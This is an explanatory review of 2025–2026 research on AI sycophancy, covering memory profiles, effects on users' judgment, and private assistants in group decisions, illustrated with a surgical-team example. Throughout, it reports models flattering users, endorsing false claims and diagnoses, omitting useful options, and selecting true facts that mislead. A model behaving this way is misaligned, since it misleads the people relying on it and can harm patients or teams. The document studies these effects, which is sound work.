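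How users presented themselves also mattered more than the profile did. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. A surgeon who asks "What am I missing?" may therefore get a more critical answer than one who says the decision is final, whatever the assistant has stored about them.

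Extra text alone doesn't explain the profile's effect. A profile of somebody else made no detectable difference, and a long conversation about unrelated math, science and coding reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. A long personal conversation without a profile raised it by 1.7 points, and a conversation with a different person raised it by 2.2 points. The personal tone of a conversation may therefore matter more than what it reveals about the user.

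The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The total increase was 2.4 points when that conversation was about unrelated technical questions and 3.5 points when it was the user's own. The riskiest situation tested was therefore a new chat that begins with a profile, which is roughly the surgeon's situation when asking about tomorrow's patient.

These messages are a harsher test than everyday use. The AI that wrote them looked for a weak point in each person, such as pride in their credentials or a belief that disagreement is cold. A matching profile given to the assistant included the trait that the message exploited. An anesthetist's question about a patient's heart would not normally be designed to exploit such a trait.

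None of the messages contained a valid claim, so the experiment can't show how a profile affects agreement with users who are right. If one in ten of the surgeon's claims needs correcting and the average effect carries over unchanged, the profile would cause about 0.7 extra wrong endorsements per 100 claims. That number is small, but even one wrong endorsement could be serious if it concerned the patient's heart.

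### Why other experiments find larger effects

Jain and colleagues used two weeks of conversations in which 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then had five models answer ten questions based on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster at fault. The models answered with no background, with a student's actual conversations, or with a memory profile made from those conversations.

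| Model | Sycophantic answers, no background | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

In this test, GPT 5.1 did not become measurably more agreeable when given information about its user. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a memory profile added 45 points here, while the profile in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment added only about two. This may be because Jain and colleagues also instructed the model to personalize its answer. They suspect that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Even long conversations unrelated to the student increased agreement by 5 to 15 points in three of the five models, which also suggests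 that the models weren't responding only to what they knew about the user.

Jain and colleagues tested separately whether models adopt a user's viewpoint. The students rated how well explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched better when the model could accurately infer the student's politics. This could matter for an assistant that has stored months of the surgeon's opinions, because it wouldn't need to guess them.

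Wang and colleagues found that giving 13 models a user profile worsened their sycophancy scores by an average of 61.7%. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score means the reply moved further toward the user's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49 without a profile and 1 with one. Yet in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the same model agreed inappropriately with only about 1.5% of messages even with a profile.

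Much of this difference comes from the two measures. A reply can move toward what the user wants without endorsing anything false, for example by recommending a safe job to someone who values security. That may be good advice, but in a team it could still bias the discussion. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side. A surgeon who likes keyhole surgery and an anesthetist who distrusts it might therefore get opposite advice about the same patient.

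Profiles also made the models omit useful options. Wang and colleagues compiled the options that models suggested in response to requests for advice, then identified which would be useful to each invented user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one. If the surgeon's assistant never mentioned postponing the operation, a test that looks only for false statements would miss the omission.

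In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) used 1,700 test items to study what they call over-personalization, which includes irrelevant references to the user, repetitive answers and sycophancy. Adding a memory system lowered the overall score by between 26% and 61%, but only about a quarter of the items concern sycophancy, so this drop is weak evidence about agreement. The separate scores for resisting false factual claims are more useful. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

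Some of the items refer to past events that aren't in the user's history. Similarly, a surgeon might write that the cardiologist has already approved the operation, "as I told you last week," when the assistant has no record of being told. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false memories fell from 68 to between 22 and 27 when it had a memory system.

Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems retrieved facts about the user even when they were irrelevant to the question. The models then gave each word of this material, on average, more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention measures how heavily a model weights each part of its input while writing. This result fits with the finding that irrelevant background can change an answer, but it doesn't prove that the memories caused the sycophancy.

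### Warmth without agreement

A warmer assistant doesn't necessarily agree more. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) compared the answers nine models gave with and without a description of an invented user's age, job, personality and other traits. An AI judge picked which answer in each pair was more validating, and which more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem. If personalization made no difference, the judge would pick the personalized answer half the time.

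For personal advice, the personalized answer was more validating in 66% of comparisons but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%, so personalization also made the models more willing to question the user. In moral disputes, it made them more validating but did not change how readily they accepted the user's framing. In debates, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. On factual questions, personalization had no systematic effect on sycophancy.

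The surgeon is asking for advice, so this is some of the better evidence that a personalized assistant might challenge the plan. But the descriptions contained traits, not opinions about the question, and the models often used those traits to reinterpret the problem. An assistant told that the anesthetist is cautious and dislikes conflict might treat a justified doubt about the patient's heart as a sign of anxiety, and offer help with that instead.

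Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of a model argue for ten rounds. The copy defending a position became more likely to give it up as the argument went on. A description of its opponent didn't significantly increase this tendency, but arguments that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. An assistant might likewise keep its position when told that the user is a surgeon, but give it up when the surgeon vividly describes similar patients who did well.

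### When the user brings a diagnosis

Users also reveal their views in the question itself, and switching off stored memories can't prevent that. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to this in medical diagnosis. They took 1,391 cases from exam questions and published case reports and rewrote them as patients' own accounts. Each model read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then pushed back three times without adding any medical facts.

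The patient's belief could be correct, wrong but close to the correct diagnosis, or far from it. Some patients blamed an unrelated organ, and some named a disease that doesn't exist. How wrong the belief is matters because a doctor should take a plausible mistake more seriously than an absurd one.

On average, the models made the patient's false belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted beliefs that were close to correct 10.7% of the time and never adopted an invented disease. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, adopted invented diseases half the time, and a version of it with extra medical training did so 26% of the time.

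When patients expressed only mild disagreement, without suggesting a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. Some of those changes could have been improvements, but on the exam questions every model became less accurate after patients argued for a false belief. When the belief was close to the truth, accuracy fell by 11 to 32 points.

The models had no stored information about the patients, so this is evidence about sycophancy in general, not personalization. It is relevant to doctors because the models resisted plausible mistakes least, and a surgeon or anesthetist who gets something wrong is likely to have a plausible reason. However, the consultations were simulated, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction.

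### Where the agreeableness comes from

A common explanation is that models learn to flatter people from human feedback. Developers ask people to choose between two answers, then train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones. If people choose answers that agree with them, the model should learn to agree.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreeable answers in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, the chosen answer was more agreeable 36% of the time and less agreeable 25% of the time, and in the rest the two were equally agreeable. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, had a similar gap. In Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries and was designed to study differences in values, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points.

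People's preference for more agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and it varied widely where it wasn't. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment participants slightly favored the less agreeable one. Human choices may therefore contribute to sycophancy, but people don't uniformly favor it. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they couldn't tell how much training amplifies a weak preference.

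Developers also use AI judges that score answers against written criteria called rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views," and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

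They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. The difference went the same way for all 20 values, grew as training continued, and was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points.

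The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

Training could explain why a model tends to please users, and the model could use a profile to work out what would please a particular person. Kelley and Riedl found some support for this in debates, where models were more open to users whose descriptions suggested they wanted validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a faint pattern of this kind, so it is not clear that models work out who wants to be flattered.

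Developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. An assistant that discourages sound plans would also be a problem for a team because it would raise unnecessary objections. A good general result may not hold once a model has a user profile. In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy test, GPT-5.4 scored 76 out of 100 without a profile but 10 with one.

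### Experts, teams and months of use

The users in these experiments were students or invented people, not surgeons or pilots asking about their own work, and many of their claims were easier to refute than an expert's would be. A profile that identifies the user as a senior surgeon might make an assistant defer more, but it might also lead it to give a more technical answer, with evidence the surgeon could check. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

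They also score each answer separately, without considering its effect on other people. In a team, it matters how the answers fit together. Assistants that tend to agree with their users could give a surgeon and an anesthetist opposite advice, but could also push them toward the same mistake if both have said that they value efficiency.

The largest gap in the research is long-term use. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations but used them as background for ten fixed questions. Over several months, a surgeon's assistant would influence the surgeon's opinions and then store those opinions as facts about its user. An experiment could track this by giving several doctors the same patient's notes every month and comparing what each doctor's assistant left out.

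## What does an agreeable assistant do to one person's judgment?

An assistant's agreement matters to a team only if it changes what the user thinks or does. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot were surer afterward that they had been right than people who talked to a critical one. In the other, people who consulted an agreeable chatbot moved away from their first inclination. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each experiment compared the chatbot with.

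### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed these actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

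These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. On general requests for advice, a typical model did so for only about 885 of 3,027 questions. The models are also old by now. According to Cheng's preprint of the same research, the tests ran from March through August 2025 and included GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a single reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a seven-point scale, between people who got the agreeable version and people who got the critical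 one.

| | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, which is closer to a surgeon asking about a patient. The effects also appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the quarrel, where 75% apologized or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after agreeable advice.

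Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgment. The content may have mattered more, since agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. For the surgeon, the equivalent would be an answer that never explains why an anesthetist might worry.

However, the experiments had no comparison group that got neutral advice or none at all. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much the agreeable chatbot raised people's confidence and how much the critical one lowered it. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some people may have become willing to apologize for things they had every right to do.

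### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison. In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how large a taxpayer's bill would be. Many of the decisions involved real payments.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then went straight to a final answer. For another third, they discussed the problem with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes. For the rest, they talked to a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. In both kinds of chat, the suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

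The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favored the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they would have without the chatbot. The table gives the gap between their average answers in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers to a question typically vary.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-sycophantic chatbot |
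|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | None given | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Making the chatbot more sycophantic undid nearly all of this but did not push people further apart than they were without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although in many of them the change was small enough to be chance. Pricing two bags of coffee was the only task with even weak evidence that it widened the gap. Moral decisions did not show a different pattern from the other tasks.

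Most experts did not expect this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people apart. The survey had just asked them how sycophantic they expected the chatbot to be, which may have made them more pessimistic.

The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of the 102 other models to which Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the chatbot had no user profile, and profiles often make models agree more. If a profile raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, these results suggest that the surgeon would lose most of the moderating effect.

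Judgments can converge without becoming more accurate. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a small improvement. Most of the tasks had no correct answer, so the narrower gap doesn't show that people chose better on those. Convergence would harm a team if its members were moving toward the same mistake.

### Do people see through flattery?

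Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it. Suppose a surgeon thinks a plan is 70% likely to be sound, and an impartial assistant approves 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones. Its approval should raise the surgeon's estimate to 95%. Now suppose the surgeon knows that a flattering assistant approves 98% of sound plans and 60% of unsound ones. Its approval should raise the estimate only to 79%, but its objection should lower the estimate to 10%, compared with 21% after an impartial assistant's objection.

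A user who discounts in this way can learn from a biased adviser, as long as the adviser is no more biased than the user expects. This would explain why the ordinary chatbot helped and why extra sycophancy, which participants had no reason to expect, reduced the benefit. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than less frequent users did.

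Some other explanations had less support. People did not moderate their views more when they chatted for longer or when the chatbot asked more questions, so extra time to think is probably not the reason. There was also no sign that praise made criticism easier to accept. These findings are correlations within the experiment, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between chatbots.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair," which is some evidence that people don't knowingly discount flattery. People might still adjust for it out of habit, without being able to say that they do. Or they might have learned something useful from the facts the ordinary chatbot gave them and from the 38% of its arguments that went against their leaning.

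### How true statements can mislead

Even a user who reasons perfectly can go wrong if an assistant chooses which facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulation. A user who doesn't know which of two claims is true talks to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user states a view, and the chatbot looks at two new facts and reports one of them. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim.

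Suppose an operation is unsafe but the user says it is safe. In each round, the chatbot has two facts to choose from, and each independently has a 60% chance of pointing to danger. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so it reports something reassuring 40% of the time. A chatbot that looks for a true fact to support the user fails only when both point to danger, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds, so the user hears something reassuring 64% of the time.

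A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial should multiply the odds that the operation is safe by 1.5 after each reassuring fact and divide them by 1.5 after each worrying one. The odds then drift toward the truth if the chatbot really is impartial, but an agreeable chatbot makes them drift toward the user's mistaken view for as long as the user keeps stating it, even though every fact is true. A user who started at even odds would be more than 99% sure the operation is safe after hearing 12 more reassuring facts than worrying ones.

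Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened less often when the chatbot was forced to tell the truth, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Users also went badly wrong much less often in another version, where they were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was. But a truthful chatbot still misled them more than an impartial one did if at least a fifth of the truthful chatbot's replies were sycophantic. These users found flattery harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made facts up.

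Discounting can therefore work on average and still fail some users. Conlon and Schwardmann measured averages, so a few of their participants could have become much more extreme without changing the overall result. But Chandra and colleagues' simulated users had no source of information except the chatbot, whereas a surgeon can also read the patient's notes and consult an anesthetist.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea with 557 people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot showed them another sequence that followed the rule. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess, or 2, 8, 14, which rules it out. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each of three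 guesses.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Most of its users were wrong, and on average they became slightly more confident. People who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence but were five times as likely to find the rule. Another group used a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but also had no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not appear to make things worse.

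This experiment also lacked a group that worked without AI. Participants got every new sequence from the chatbot and couldn't test their own. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot could offer counterarguments, facts and sometimes the right answer, which gave its users many more ways to discover a mistake.

### Facts and praise in political arguments

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, some with one that challenged them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and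 dogs.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and one without special instructions did not make them significantly more extreme. These shifts are small, though they came from a single brief conversation.

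Another of the experiments separated facts from praise. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeable one. This difference did not appear when the chatbots validated or disagreed without giving facts. Praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests they were not consciously discounting flattery.

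*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result for ranked-choice voting, a less familiar issue. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes to it, and a sycophantic tone affected them less. An assistant that stopped complimenting the surgeon but still left out the case for postponing would therefore probably do almost as much harm.

An assistant can also argue against its user. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans write about contested political issues. Most did so in conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Some participants defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it, which the researchers call an attitude-congruent dialogue. Others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. A small group wrote essays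 alone.

People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who defended their view in an essay. Whether the chatbot was combative or cooperative made little difference.

The chatbot was less helpful when it defended a person's own view and the person argued against it. People in this group said they understood the other side less well than people who did the same exercise alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an apparently knowledgeable chatbot argue for what people already believed discouraged them from reconsidering it. Only 58 people wrote essays, so both comparisons with working alone are rough.

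This suggests that listing reasons to postpone could be less useful to the surgeon if the assistant keeps answering them. It might be better to write the list without the assistant, or to defend the plan while the assistant argues against it.

### Why the results differ

Sorting the experiments by what they compared removes most of the contradiction:

| Subject | Agreeable chatbot compared with a less agreeable one | Ordinary chatbot compared with no advice on the subject |
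|---|---|---|
| Personal quarrels | People surer that they were right | Not tested |
| Political opinions | Views more extreme and more certain | No significant increase in extremity |
| Thirty decisions | People with opposite leanings further apart | People with opposite leanings closer together |
| Number rule | People more confident in their guesses | Not tested |

In the middle column, which is the one to look at when a hospital is choosing between two assistants, more agreement consistently leaves people more attached to their own view. A hospital deciding whether to let its staff use assistants at all would care more about the right-hand column, which has less evidence and shows no sign that an ordinary chatbot makes people more extreme.

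The choice of comparison also explains why two studies differ on what users like. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an agreeable chatbot to one that told them they had behaved badly, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful than the ordinary one, so people may like some agreement without wanting as much as possible.

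The outcomes also differ. Someone asking whether to apologize has a reputation to protect, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects where a person's identity is at stake. A surgical plan involves both a factual question about the patient's heart and the surgeon's pride in a technique, so neither experiment is a perfect guide.

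The effect on a user's judgment probably depends most on how much the assistant adds to what the user already knows. A chatbot can correct someone who has never seen a tax schedule by explaining it, even if it also flatters them. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it can offer little except an opinion about who is right. An experienced surgeon already knows the standard risks of keyhole surgery and may have less to learn from an assistant than the volunteers did. But an assistant could still change the surgeon's mind by pointing out something specific, such as a recent study of patients with this heart condition.

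### Judgment before a challenge from colleagues

None of these participants had to defend their answers to a colleague, so the results don't show whether agreeable assistants make people harder to correct. Conlon and Schwardmann found that after talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were more confident that they had made the best decision, even when the decision was a matter of preference. So an assistant might lead the surgeon to a more moderate plan but also make the surgeon less willing to change it at the briefing.

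Professionals may also use an assistant differently when they know a colleague will object. A surgeon who expects hard questions from the anesthetist might ask the assistant to find weaknesses in the plan, or to help rebut the anesthetist's objections. Either request could affect the surgeon's judgment more than how agreeable the assistant usually is.

Repeated use might make objections harder to tolerate. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one in which a representative sample of Americans used a sycophantic AI for three weeks. By the end, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, psychologist Anat Perry says friction with other people is unpleasant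 but "we learn from it." Colleagues in an operating room are not close friends, though, and a surgeon who finds an anesthetist's questions tiresome may still answer them properly.

Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing how sycophancy affects the quality of people's decisions, separating answers that distort the facts from answers that only flatter. To learn about teams, researchers would also have to include a colleague in the experiment. They could give surgeons a case with a hidden problem. Some surgeons would consult an ordinary assistant, some a very agreeable one, and some no assistant. An anesthetist would then raise the problem, and the researchers would record how many surgeons in each group changed the plan.

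## What happens to a group when each member has a private assistant?

Giving every member of a group a private assistant doesn't seem to suppress disagreement by itself. In the three experiments closest to the surgical case, the results depended more on the assistants' instructions than on their presence. Suggestions that promoted each user's own view moved groups further apart, while assistants that questioned or challenged their users helped groups argue or decide better. None of the three tested a professional team in which assistants had privately confirmed every member's view.

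### Suggestions that take the user's side

In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) gave people private help during political arguments. The 557 American participants met online in 60 sessions. Each session had 6 to 15 people, split into chat groups of two to four, who discussed one topic on which they disagreed, such as immigration or gun control. After every three minutes of chat, four times in all, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

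In 20 of the sessions, people wrote all their messages themselves. In another 20, GPT-4o suggested messages that fitted the participant's stance. Its instructions were to reinforce that stance "even if it is divisive" and to be firm instead of seeking compromise. In the remaining 20, the suggestions also took account of the other members' views, and the instructions were to look for common ground or use a cooperative tone. Participants could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

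| | No suggestions | Tuned to own stance | Also aware of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra messages sent | – | Up to 37.9% | Up to 20.0% |
| Sorting by opinion | No significant change | No significant difference from no suggestions | Less sorting |
| Growth per round in the distance between groups' average opinions | 0.11 points | 0.29 points | 0.05 points |

The second row shows how strongly like-minded people clustered in the same groups, from −1 to 1. Group-aware suggestions lowered this measure by 0.135, so those groups became more mixed. The last row gives distances on a seven-point scale of agreement, where the 0.05 for group-aware suggestions did not differ significantly from the 0.11 without suggestions.

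Stance-tuned suggestions moved groups further apart without significantly changing how people sorted themselves, probably because participants tended to gather in one large group while a few drifted away. For example, if eight people with mixed views average zero and two people who strongly agree with a statement form their own group, the groups' averages are three points apart, but most people are still talking to people who disagree with them.

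Participants rarely changed their opinions, so the groups changed mainly because people moved between them. About a third of participants left their group after each round, regardless of what help they had. The suggestions therefore influenced where people went more than whether they left.

A surgical team can't split up like this during an operation. Intelligence analysts have a little more freedom because they can often choose which colleague to show a draft to. An analyst whose assistant keeps reinforcing one reading of the evidence might start choosing colleagues who share it, but this is a guess based on how strangers behaved in a political chat.

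The effect on conversation matters more for a team that has to stay together. Groups without suggestions exchanged fewer messages as the session went on, while groups whose suggestions were tuned to each member's stance kept talking. This suggests that tuning an assistant to its user's views doesn't have to make a group quieter. But more messages don't necessarily mean more useful objections, and these participants were anonymous, with no senior colleague to fear.

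People who relied more on the suggestions also sent more messages, with a correlation of 0.54 in the stance-tuned sessions. Huq and colleagues think this gave the heaviest AI users more influence over the discussion. In a team that works partly by text, the member who relies most on an assistant could dominate the discussion without knowing more than the others.

### Prompts to share facts and reconsider

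In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) compared private assistants with a shared one. They gave 138 groups of three online volunteers a hidden-profile task with three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings, and the other two had three each. All three members could see one of the best candidate's exceptional ratings, but the other three ratings were divided between two members. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so every group had one member with reason to favor the best one.

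In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat and could step in after a new message. It could summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate if the group was agreeing too quickly. Half of these groups had one assistant that posted to everyone. In the other half, each member had an assistant whose messages nobody else could see.

The assistants had no information about how the candidates had been rated. A private assistant had access to the names of the subjects its user had information about, such as teaching, but not to the information itself. Similarly, in the surgical case, the nurse's assistant would have access to the fact that the nurse had talked to the patient, but not to what the patient had said.

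| | No assistant | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three voted for the best candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Facts about the best candidate that only one member had known and that came out in discussion | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Extra messages agreeing with a choice | – | 57% | 59% |

Shared and private assistants both helped, and 26 of 46 groups reached the correct answer with each. With so few groups, the true difference could still be about 20 percentage points in either direction. Only the shared assistant significantly increased the number of facts that came up, but the difference in facts between shared and private assistants could be due to chance.

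Why the private assistants helped is less clear. For a given amount of discussion, groups with private assistants repeated facts that everyone already knew roughly half as often as unassisted groups did. They may also have made better use of the facts that came up. When the discussion had given all three members enough information to identify the best candidate, 10 of 12 groups with private assistants voted for that candidate, compared with 9 of 15 unassisted groups. That is too few groups to establish whether the assistants improved how members used the facts.

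Another possible explanation is that the assistants pushed members to agree without bringing out new facts. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. An assistant could raise the success rate just by persuading a lone holdout to join the other two, but this would do harm if the other two were wrong. A push toward agreement would be even riskier in a group whose members all favored the same wrong candidate, and Córdova and colleagues did not test such groups.

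Even so, this is the best evidence that private assistants can help a group use its members' knowledge. These assistants worked very differently from the surgeon's assistant in the invented case. They had no record of their users' opinions, and they sent more than half of their users a message arguing against the group's emerging choice.

Participants rated the shared assistant higher on seven of eight questions about their experience. One participant with a private assistant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member." Members of a real team might react the same way, especially if they suspected that a colleague's assistant was encouraging the colleague to resist them.

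### Questions before the discussion

In the surgical example, team members consult their assistants the evening before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with similar timing. The 1,173 American participants read about a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, then spent seven minutes preparing alone before discussing it in groups of three.

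Some participants prepared with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how someone on the other side might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video.

An AI judge then scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Answering the questions in writing made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

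The improvement came mainly from the 303 groups whose members started on opposite sides, where it was 0.38 standard deviations. The 88 groups without opposing sides showed no detectable gain, but with only about 30 of them per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. If the result carries over to surgical teams, questions like these would help most when someone already has a doubt, and might do little when everyone already agrees on the plan.

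The chatbot also led people to reconsider earlier. During the preparation, 30% of people who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. Changing one's mind earlier could matter in surgery, where it is easier to postpone an operation the evening before than on the day.

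Li and colleagues measured how well people argued about policies that had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the groups would have caught more errors. The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the arguments, so it might favor the kind of reasoning that the chatbot's questions encouraged. This is less of a concern because the researchers found its scores consistent with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages.

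People did better with this chatbot than when working alone, perhaps because it asked questions and left them to make the arguments. The chatbot that defended people's own views in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did not produce this improvement.

### What the assistants had instructions to do

The private assistants in these experiments had four kinds of instructions:

| Experiment | Instructions | Result |
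|---|---|---|
| Huq and colleagues | Reinforce the user's stance | More messages, and groups further apart |
| Huq and colleagues | Express the user's stance while acknowledging others | More mixed groups |
| Córdova and colleagues | Summarize, nudge and challenge | More groups unanimous for the right answer |
| Li and colleagues | Ask neutral questions | Better-argued discussion, mainly where members disagreed |

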